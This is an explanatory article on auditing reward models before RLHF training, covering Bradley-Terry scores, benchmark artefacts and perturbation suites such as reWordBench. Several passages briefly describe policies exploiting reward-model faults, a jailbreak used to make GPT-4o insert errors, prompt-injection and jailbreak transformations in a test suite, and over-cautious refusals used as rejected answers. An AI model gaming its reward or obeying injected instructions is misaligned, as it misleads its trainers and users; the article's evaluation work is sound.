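# Auditing reward models under realistic perturbations before using them to align language models

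## Reward models and what it means to audit one

A reward model scores answers to a prompt as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give answers that people would prefer. An audit under realistic perturbations checks, before that training begins, whether the reward model still scores the better answer higher when prompts and answers vary as they do in use, such as when a user mistypes a word or an answer is in Markdown or Spanish.

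Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding its successes, and in a game like Go the rules determine what counts as success. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most language tasks have no such rules, so developers need a reward model built from data. Mathematics and code are partial exceptions, since a program can often check the result.

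Rule-based checks have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives fairly direct evidence that learned reward models still matter. The researchers trained one small base model several times with the same algorithm and number of prompts, varying only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. With a rule-based check on maths problems, the model reached a win rate of 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. With a reward model on chat prompts, it reached 61.2% and scored about the same as the other run on a standard set of maths problems (79.2% against 79.8%). Another language model judged the open-ended answers, so the win rates call for some caution, but on a second benchmark the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting.

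### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

People can usually say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an ideal one. Reward models are therefore trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The labels may come from people, from known correct answers or from another language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained using a reward model. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model learns from labels that people disagree about, and perfect agreement with new human labels is not a sensible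 target.

A formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry connects scores to preferences. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. The probability of preferring the chosen answer is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

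This probability is the reward model's preference confidence. Equal scores give 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training chooses parameters that make the labels in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. A score of 2.0 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

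The scale of the scores does matter, and it varies widely between reward models. Yin and colleagues had to divide their reward model's scores by 20 to bring them close to the range of a check that gives 0 or 1. On a wide scale the formula saturates, so halving a score difference from 10 to 5 lowers the confidence by less than 0.01. An auditor should look at the range of a model's scores before interpreting a small drop.

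### How training and selection use the scores

The policy is the language model that developers train, or whose answers they select, to score well on the reward model. In training, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

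where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training started. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model. It averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets the price. At the value of 0.05 that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an answer that has become twenty times as probable costs 0.05 × 3.0, or 0.15 points of reward.

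According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. But an auditor can't take this safeguard for granted. Ivison and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.0325 for their larger reward models, and Yin and colleagues set it to zero. In each of Yin and colleagues' runs, the policy produced 60 batches of 1,024 answers. A reward model that supplied the whole reward therefore scored about 61,000 answers, each of which was a chance for a systematic fault in its scores to shape the policy.

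Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without any training. The developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) raised the share of grade-school maths problems that an older Gemini model solved from 73% to 93.4% by selecting among its answers this way. Developers also use reward models to pick answers as data for further training. Best-of-n selection depends only on which answer scores highest, but the training objective also depends on the size of the differences between scores, so a fault that preserves the order can still do harm during training.

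### Three ways to produce a score

The notion of suitability used below comes from *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which audited 26 reward models from three families: discriminative models, generative models and models trained by direct preference optimization. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division, while *RRC* (2026) counts only the discriminative and generative designs as mainstream. An auditor has to know a model's family because it determines what the "score" is and what access is needed to obtain it.

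A discriminative reward model is a language model with a scoring layer on top. The language model processes the prompt and the answer, and the scoring layer turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number by taking a weighted sum. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by removing the layer that a language model normally uses to pick its next token and training the rest to output a score. To audit such a model, one runs it on each answer and records the score.

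A generative reward model judges solutions and keeps its ability to write text. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model reads a problem and a solution and is asked whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". The model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, in which case they sample 32 rationales and average the probabilities. In one of their examples, a man replaces cable television with streaming services, two of which cost \$10 each. The solution overlooks the word "each" and gets the sum wrong. A discriminative model scored it 0.999 out of 1, while the generative model, after reasoning step by step, scored it 0.0015. They chose this example to support their argument, but the generative models also did better on average in their tests.

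Zang and colleagues use a generative judge somewhat differently. They put both answers into one prompt, have the model end its assessment with a verdict of A or B, and take the logarithm of each letter's probability as the score of that answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns these scores into $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, which is A's share of the two letters' combined probability. Each score depends on both answers, so the same answer can get a different score when it is paired with a different one. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used with a judge that returns only the letter, because the scores cannot be computed without the probabilities.

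Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the trained policy nonetheless contains a reward, which one can read off as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

An answer scores high if training has made it more probable. The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) notes that the calculation requires both the trained model and its reference model. Where the reference model is unavailable, Zang and colleagues set its probability to 1, so the score measures only how probable the text is under the trained model. This tends to penalise long answers, since every further token multiplies in another probability below 1. Even when both models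 are available, implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

### One pair before and after a perturbation

The following example uses invented numbers but the same arithmetic as a real audit. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The chosen answer gives six minutes and the rejected answer fifteen. The auditor scores both answers with the reward model, then adds two typing errors to the question and scores the same answers again.

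| | Original prompt | Prompt with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen answer | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Score of the rejected answer | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Preference confidence | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Chosen answer ranked higher | yes | yes |

The standard measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. This pair counts as correct in both columns, so accuracy does not change. But the confidence has fallen from 0.73 to 0.52, close to a coin toss, and one more typing error might reverse the ranking.

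The loss would matter in training too. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues implies that the ideal solution of the training objective multiplies the starting odds between two answers by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the difference in score. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a difference of 1.0 multiplies the odds in favour of the six-minute answer by about 485 million, and a difference of 0.1 multiplies them by about 7. No actual training run reaches the ideal solution, so these figures are not literal predictions. But changing only the spelling of the question has made the incentive to give the right answer far weaker.

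The typos are a perturbation, a defined change to the prompt or the answers. Other examples are paraphrase, a stray web link after the question, Markdown formatting and translation. The typos are a fair test because they are ranking-preserving. Six minutes is still the better answer, so a sound reward model should still score it higher.

Zang and colleagues call a reward model suitable under a given perturbation if its average preference confidence falls by no more than a set margin. The average is taken over a whole set of pairs, so a large drop on the egg question alone need not make a model unsuitable. If confidence drops by 0.21 on this pair but by only 0.03 on average, and the auditor has set a margin of 0.05, the model is suitable under typos. The margin has no standard value, so the auditor must choose it based on how much risk is acceptable in the application. Because the average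 over any finite set of pairs will rise or fall somewhat by chance, Zang and colleagues add a statistical test to identify real drops.

Calling a reward model "suitable" is incomplete without naming the perturbation, because the same model may be suitable under typos and unsuitable under translation. Suitability also does not imply quality. A model that gave every answer the same score would be useless, but its confidence would be 0.50 before and after any perturbation, so it would never show a drop.

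An audit can also miss a bias that affects both answers equally, because the reward model's confidence depends only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose a reward model adds a full point to any answer in Markdown. If the auditor converts both answers to Markdown, the bonus cancels and the confidence doesn't change. A policy trained on these rewards would still learn to use Markdown, because it can vary the format of its answers. To detect the bonus, the auditor has to reformat only one of the two answers.

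### Who runs an audit, and what it decides

The natural auditor is the team about to train a policy. It knows which languages, formats and user habits the policy will have to handle, and it suffers the consequences if it chooses a bad reward model. The reward model's developer can also run the audit before release. So can an outsider who is able to get numerical scores, which is easy with a published discriminative model but much harder with a commercial judge whose token probabilities aren't available.

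An audit should take place after the reward model is finished and before policy training begins. It requires only modest compute at that point, since the auditor just scores the same pairs in their original and changed forms. Finding a fault later requires a training run first, and even the small runs of Yin and colleagues took around three hours each on eight GPUs, not counting evaluation. An audit also does not cover a later reward model, which has new parameters. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, describe a cycle in which labellers compare answers from the newest policy and a new reward model is trained on those comparisons.

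A team uses the audit result to decide whether to use the reward model as it is, repair it, restrict it or reject it. Using it as it is is reasonable if its accuracy is adequate and its confidence holds under the perturbations the policy will actually meet. Repair makes sense when the problem is limited to something identifiable, such as translated answers, and the team can produce training pairs that contain it. If the team can't produce those pairs, it may restrict the model instead, for example by training the policy only on English prompts or by using a rule-based check for mathematics. Rejection is appropriate when the model's confidence drops under many ordinary changes or its accuracy was poor to begin with.

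In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe a good accuracy score as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They found that high-scoring reward models often improved a policy little when the two came from different base models. They recommend taking the recipe of a strong reward model, meaning its data and training method, and applying it within one's own setup. Doing so produces a new reward model that nobody has tested, so that is the model to audit, rather than the published one.

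## Why a high benchmark score is not enough

A team choosing a reward model usually looks first at its ranking accuracy on a public benchmark. Leading reward models score above 90% on RewardBench, the best-known of these, released in 2024. Such a score overstates how well the model will work in training. The test pairs may contain cues that give away the right answer, and even without such cues, accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the trained policy. The average can also hide a weakness in one area, and the model can rank responses correctly for a bad reason.

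### Cues that give the answer away

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution always put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always put it after a header reading "# Answer". A reward model could score 100% by looking for the box, without checking any mathematics. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, a collection of altered RewardBench pairs, and ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied on the box alone would have fallen to 0%, so even the worst-affected model was mostly responding to the content. But swapping the formats reversed more than a fifth of its rankings, a weakness that was not visible in its original score.

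Cues like this arise when benchmark builders produce the chosen and rejected answers in different ways. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object that builders often make a wrong answer by damaging a right one or by altering the prompt, which biases what the errors look like. Malik and colleagues saw this effect while building RewardBench 2. For its factual questions, they collected natural mistakes as well as mistakes they had instructed a language model to insert. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural, so they seem to spot inserted errors more easily. Natural mistakes alone would have given too few test items, so the finished benchmark mixes 213 natural cases with 269 inserted ones, which probably makes its factual section somewhat easier than real use.

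A benchmark score can also depend on which language models wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A benchmark whose chosen answers came mostly from one family of models would inflate the scores of reward models built from that family.

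A reward model can also do well because its training data contained the test prompts, or because its developers kept tuning it until the score rose. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for their own benchmark. Malik and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but the newer benchmark is harder by design. Most of its questions involve picking the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A more suggestive finding is that the two benchmarks agreed less closely on outside reward models than on those the researchers had trained themselves, which they take as a possible sign that developers had optimised for the older benchmark. A team that trained its own reward model can search its data for benchmark prompts, but an outsider usually can't.

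### How loosely accuracy predicts the trained policy

The most reliable way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one, but this costs too much to do routinely. A few groups have done it for a limited number of reward models to see whether benchmark scores predicted the results.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the true judge, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it was optimised for the stand-in:

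$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the true judge's average score for a policy's answers. The starting policy is $\pi_0$, the policy optimised for the stand-in is $\pi$, and the policy optimised for the true judge is $\pi^*$. A value of 1 means that optimising for the stand-in worked as well as optimising for the true judge, and a value of 0 means that it did not improve on the starting policy.

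Stand-ins with higher accuracy on RewardBench generally did better. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But stand-ins of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

To see why, suppose that a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Its accuracy $a$ on randomly drawn pairs then determines how much of any rise in the score is real. Wen and colleagues work out this relation numerically, but their equations also reduce to a short formula:

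$$\text{real share of a rise in score} = \cos^2\big(180^\circ \times (1-a)\big).$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths is. If reward models made only random errors like these, an auditor could predict from accuracy how much overoptimization to expect.

The experiments didn't fit the formula well. As Wen and colleagues raised n in best-of-n sampling, true quality held up in some combinations and declined in others with similar accuracy. They suspect a cause besides independent noise. Systematic errors would have this effect. A reward model that gives extra points for a boxed answer gives the policy the same thing to exploit on every prompt, while random errors give it nothing consistent to exploit. Accuracy counts both kinds of error alike, but a perturbation test checks for the systematic kind, which is the main reason to run one on a model that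 already scores well.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues was artificial because it used a reward model in place of human judgement, whereas Frick and colleagues used human votes. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 sampled answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned the scores into nine sets of preference pairs and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three models without this training.

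The reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how people rated the policies. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model they had started from, though the differences were within the margin of error. The best predictor of people's ratings was accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preferences, with a correlation of 0.77. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only nine reward models and the researchers compared many possible predictors. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

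A negative correlation here is compatible with the positive one that Wen and colleagues found. Their ten reward models differed in quality by design, whereas the nine in the Arena experiment all scored well on the benchmark. Among such strong models, much of the remaining difference in score may come from artefacts and tuning.

RewardBench 2 shows both patterns in one experiment. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same policy, an early 8-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 model. Before PPO, this policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks. The table shows some of the results. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tasks, so its figures are not comparable with the PPO figures.

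| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, highest score | 68.5 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Matched, second-lowest score | 55.5 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Matched, lowest score | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Flipped labels, highest score | 41.4 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Flipped labels, lowest score | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, highest score | 72.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
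| Trained on different prompts, lowest score | 65.8 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

"Matched" here means that the reward model was from the Tulu family and was trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues call such reward models "on-policy", but the term "on-policy answers" refers to answers produced by the policy itself.

The nine strong matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy was trained on the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The design may hide some differences because each policy is reported at its best point during training, so any damage a reward model did after that point would not show.

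Among the five mismatched models, the benchmark ranking was exactly the reverse of the PPO ranking. The top scorer improved the policy by 0.4 points, compared with 6.6 points for the matched model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. Poor results did not require a large mismatch, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Checking another benchmark would not have helped, because reward models that did poorly in PPO also scored high on RewardBench and two others.

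When Malik and colleagues used those same five models for best-of-16 selection, the models finished in their benchmark order. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of this kind of selection. One likely reason is that best-of-n sampling can move the language model's output only a limited distance. Wen and colleagues give that distance as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, measured in the same way as the drift penalty in policy training, so choosing among 16 answers corresponds to a drift of about 1.8. PPO has no such fixed limit, and a policy can move on to answers quite unlike those in the benchmark.

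The 0.87 figure also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that there was less for a reward model to decide.

A newer benchmark has not yet been shown to predict downstream performance reliably. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which the chosen answer meets one particular user's wishes and the rejected answer ignores them. The rank correlation between accuracy on these pairs and downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised test sets. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a robust proxy for downstream performance, but they compared just six reward models, using a very small policy of half a billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about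 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test. They defend the rankings on the grounds that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, which makes the accuracies fairly precise but still leaves only six models to compare.

A decent score is still necessary, as Malik and colleagues maintain. The worst of the reward models with flipped labels lowered its policy's performance from 54.1 to 38.0, and any team that checked its score of 6.1 would have seen the problem. Once several candidates have decent scores, a lead of five or ten points is weak evidence of which will train the better policy. Malik and colleagues also note that the spread of a reward model's scores over a policy's answers affects training, and ranking accuracy does not measure this spread.

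### What an average hides

Two reward models with nearly the same average can have very different weaknesses. On RewardBench 2, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 76.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, averages 77.7. But on the benchmark's prompts with exact constraints, such as an instruction to answer without the letter u, QRM-Gemma scores 37.2 and Gemini scores 57.5. A team training a policy to follow formatting rules would need to know about this difference, which the averages don't show.

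A reward model's accuracy in its weakest areas may matter more than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in the worst categories predicted human votes on the policy slightly better than average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. The difference is too small to prove much with nine reward models, but the explanation is plausible and is a reason to report audit results for each perturbation separately.

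Other weaknesses lie outside what the benchmark measures. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their accuracy on questions of safety, moral norms and ethics. They also compared the scores with each model's gender bias, which they measured by changing only the pronoun in sentences about people in various occupations. RewardBench scores correlated strongly with average accuracy (rank correlation 0.80) but had almost no correlation with the size of the gender bias (−0.09).

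The 0.80 correlation covers 24 models, 11 of which were policies trained with DPO and scored through their implicit reward. Among the 13 dedicated reward models alone, the correlation drops to 0.48, which is not statistically significant. Part of the 0.80 correlation therefore reflects a difference between the two types of model.

Even a direct measure of bias can mislead if it is averaged. In a second test, each reward model scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. One popular model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scored the stereotype higher in 51% of pairs, which looks close to neutral. But the figure was 64% for gender, 58% for professions and 43% for race, and these opposite tendencies cancelled out in the average. A policy trained on this model could still absorb the gender stereotypes, because training uses the score for each response rather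 than the average.

The wording of the test affected some results even more than the choice of category. On one set of moral questions, a reward model with a RewardBench score of 95.0 picked the acceptable action in only 39% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to the prompt, the same model got 99.6% right. They conclude that the low figure reflected the test format rather than the model's ethical judgement. A benchmark that puts its questions in only one way can't show an auditor how much the model's accuracy depends on that wording.

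### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also rank a pair correctly for reasons that have little to do with quality. This is easiest to see in generative reward models, which can write out their reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by 19 language models with those of human experts for the same preference pairs. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points and asked each model for its five most important reasons. Another language model then compared the two lists, matching each reason to at most one human point. A model's rationale consistency is the share of human points it recovers.

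In one example, a user wants short adverts, of up to 100 characters each, that urge people to play a game called Tips in advance. The experts preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the game's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, made the same choice. The rationale from o3 included the missing name and a character count, and it matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's matched none. Instead, o3-mini praised the second answer for its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the label was true. Over the whole test the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

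Training on verdicts alone seems to make this worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a generative reward model only for choosing the right answer, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded it for good reasons, consistency rose to 0.37, although the two versions earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts during training.

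The difference between the two reward models carried over to the policies trained with them. On a creative writing benchmark, the policy trained with the second version scored 69.1 and the other scored 62.0. On a set of hard general prompts, the gain was only about two points, and the error ranges overlapped. Still, these results are direct evidence that reward models can look similar when judged by their verdicts, yet produce policies of different quality.

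Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real aims, but their results could arise without any intention to deceive. More seriously, a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. It might settle on an answer first and then make up a justification, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in earlier work on written reasoning. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4, though some of the shortfall may come from sound reasons that the experts didn't mention.

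A discriminative reward model returns only a number, so an auditor cannot read its reasons. The auditor can instead change the suspected cue and see how the score changes. In the advert example, the auditor would delete the label "Under 100 Characters" from the second answer and leave the adverts unchanged. The second answer would still be the better one, so if the reward model's confidence in it drops sharply, the model was relying partly on the label.

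## Choosing the test pairs and the perturbations

Deleting a label from one advert tests only one suspicion about one pair, whereas a full audit needs a set of preference pairs and a list of changes to make to them. The auditor should choose both with the planned training run in mind. The team that will train the policy usually already has the training prompts, so it can count how many are in each language and how many contain typing errors, links or pasted text. It can also sample a few hundred answers from the starting policy to see how long they are and how often they use Markdown. If a third of the prompts are in Spanish, an audit only in English doesn't test the reward model on that third. A poor result on Chinese answers is no reason to reject the reward model if the policy will answer only in English.

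### Where the pairs come from

Public benchmarks are the easiest source of test pairs because the pairs are already labelled. Many take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by favouring the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this cue by generating both answers with the same model, GPT-4o, and keeping the difference between them small.

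For chat questions, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error. For code and maths, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt, checked them against unit tests or the known solution, and kept one right and one wrong answer. They dropped any prompt that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, which left 228 code pairs from 984 prompts.

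The safety pairs depart from the single-model design. In 157 of them, the prompt only sounds alarming, and the rejected answer is a refusal from GPT-4o under over-cautious instructions. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful, and the rejected answer comes from an uncensored Llama model. A reward model could tell the answers in those 284 pairs apart partly by recognising which model wrote each one.

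Unlike RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 has natural factual mistakes and prompts with exact constraints. An auditor can turn most of its four-answer questions into three pairs each, but those pairs share a prompt and a chosen answer, so they aren't independent evidence.

Zang and colleagues ran the same audit on pairs from different benchmarks. On chat questions, more reward models showed significant drops in confidence with RewardBench pairs than with RM-Bench pairs. On maths and safety questions, more did so with RewardBench 2 than with RM-Bench. They conclude that RM-Bench is the less demanding test. Another possible explanation is that RM-Bench's subtle errors may leave many reward models close to 0.50 before any perturbation, and confidence can fall far only if it starts high. An auditor who uses RM-Bench should check the starting confidence, since a small drop from 0.55 is weak evidence of robustness.

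Leaked test pairs can also distort an audit. In the extreme case Wu and colleagues describe, a model that has memorised the benchmark scores 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the altered ones. That drop would mostly reflect the inflated score on the original pairs.

Answers from the team's own policy match training most closely. For maths and code, an auditor can follow the method of Liu and colleagues with the policy in place of GPT-4o. Both answers then have the policy's phrasing, and the wrong one contains a mistake the policy actually makes. Open-ended answers cost more because people have to label them. Labellers often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, so a single vote is a poor label for an audit. Asking three people and keeping only the unanimous pairs gives cleaner labels, but it excludes close calls, which the reward model will often have to score in training. The policy's answers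 also become less representative as training changes the policy.

Wherever the pairs come from, the auditor shouldn't select them by the reward model's scores. If the auditor keeps only the pairs on which the model is most confident, some of those scores will be high partly because of lucky wording, and almost any rewording will lower them on average. The audit would then find a drop even if the perturbation did no particular harm.

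For most teams, it makes sense to base the decision on pairs from their own policy and also run RM-Bench, mainly to compare their results with published audits.

### Changing the prompt, both answers or only one

Changing the prompt imitates variation in how users write. The answers stay the same, so the label still holds as long as the question keeps its meaning. Changing both answers in the same way tests whether the reward model can still tell right from wrong in a new style. The auditor must change one answer and leave the other as it was to test whether style can outweigh content.

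In Liu and colleagues' example of the one-sided test, the correct answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which gives a preference confidence of 0.50. A longer version of the wrong answer, ending with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. This lowers the confidence in the correct answer to 0.46, although the remark doesn't correct the error.

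RM-Bench repeats this kind of test across the whole dataset. GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and in Markdown. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. With three versions of each answer, every prompt gives nine comparisons.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | normal | hard | hard |
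| Chosen: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In the easy comparisons, the right answer also has the more elaborate style. In the hard ones, the wrong answer does.

This design lets an auditor separate a bonus for style from the judgement of content. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a content part $q$ and a style part $s$. If the chosen answer has style $a$ and the rejected answer has style $b$, the difference between their scores is

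$$D(a,b) = (q_c - q_r) + (s_a - s_b).$$

Swapping the two styles gives $D(b,a) = (q_c - q_r) - (s_a - s_b)$. The content gap is therefore half of $D(a,b) + D(b,a)$, and the bonus for style $a$ over style $b$ is half of $D(a,b) - D(b,a)$. For example, with a content gap of 0.5 and a Markdown bonus of 1, the confidence is 0.82 when only the right answer is in Markdown, 0.38 when only the wrong one is, and 0.62 when the styles match.

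A real reward model's score may not be a simple sum of content and style effects. If the score difference between two responses changes when both are put into the same new style, style is also affecting how well the model judges content.

One-sided tests need a rejected answer that is clearly worse. If both answers are correct and differ only in polish, good formatting may be a fair reason to prefer one. An auditor should also check that the two answers in a pair match in style. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the concise answers average 40 tokens whether right or wrong, but the detailed plain answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong. A reward model that favours longer answers would therefore lose some accuracy even on the "normal" comparisons.

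### Preserving the ranking or reversing it

Most perturbations in an audit preserve the correct ranking of the answers, but an auditor also needs some that reverse it, to test whether the model responds to changes in meaning. In the egg example, changing "soft" to "hard" in the question makes fifteen minutes a better answer than six. If a reward model's confidence in six minutes only falls from 0.73 to 0.70, the model has largely failed to respond to the change.

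Without such a test, some bad reward models look robust. One that always scored the shorter cooking time higher would rank the egg pair the same way no matter how many typing errors were added. Wu and colleagues describe their robustness tests as complementary to work on sensitivity, which changes the meaning of the input and examines how the scores change.

Sensitivity tests work best with the smallest edit that changes the right answer, such as one word in the question or one fact in the chosen answer. Larger edits give the reward model other cues to react to. The auditor should report these results separately from the results for typos, because a fall in confidence counts as a failure if the edit only adds typos but as a success if it changes the question.

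### The reWordBench suite

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench. They sort them into three classes, according to how the change comes about.

| Class | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Controlled (9) | Put ten quotation marks on each side of the text; add spaces around punctuation; append a random Twitter handle; append a random Twitter link; append empty phrases such as "and true is true"; place the chosen answer before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it; place it after the prompt with a similar instruction; encode the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet; shift every letter 2 places |
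| Naturalistic (10) | Paraphrase with a language model; translate into Spanish and back, five times over; convert to speech and transcribe it; replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets; swap neighbouring letters; replace letters at random; replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard; insert letters; delete letters; delete one word |
| Domain-specific (9) | For Python, compress the code by renaming variables and removing spaces; comment "# bad" on every line of the right answer and "# good" on the wrong one; comment "# bad" on both; append the other answer's code. For maths, swap the two answer formats. For safety, wrap the prompt in one of four jailbreaks |

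Controlled changes follow a template, so they rarely damage the meaning and are easy to reproduce. Some are unrealistic, such as writing in cipher, which few users do. An auditor studying ordinary use can leave out the unrealistic ones.

Naturalistic changes are closer to real noise but can damage the content. The suite also adds typos at a higher rate than most people make them. It swaps letters in 50% of words, or replaces, inserts or deletes a letter in 30% of them. In the eleven-word question "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", the swaps would affect five or six words and the other edits about three. An auditor can measure the error rate in real prompts, then test at that rate and at a higher one to see how quickly confidence falls.

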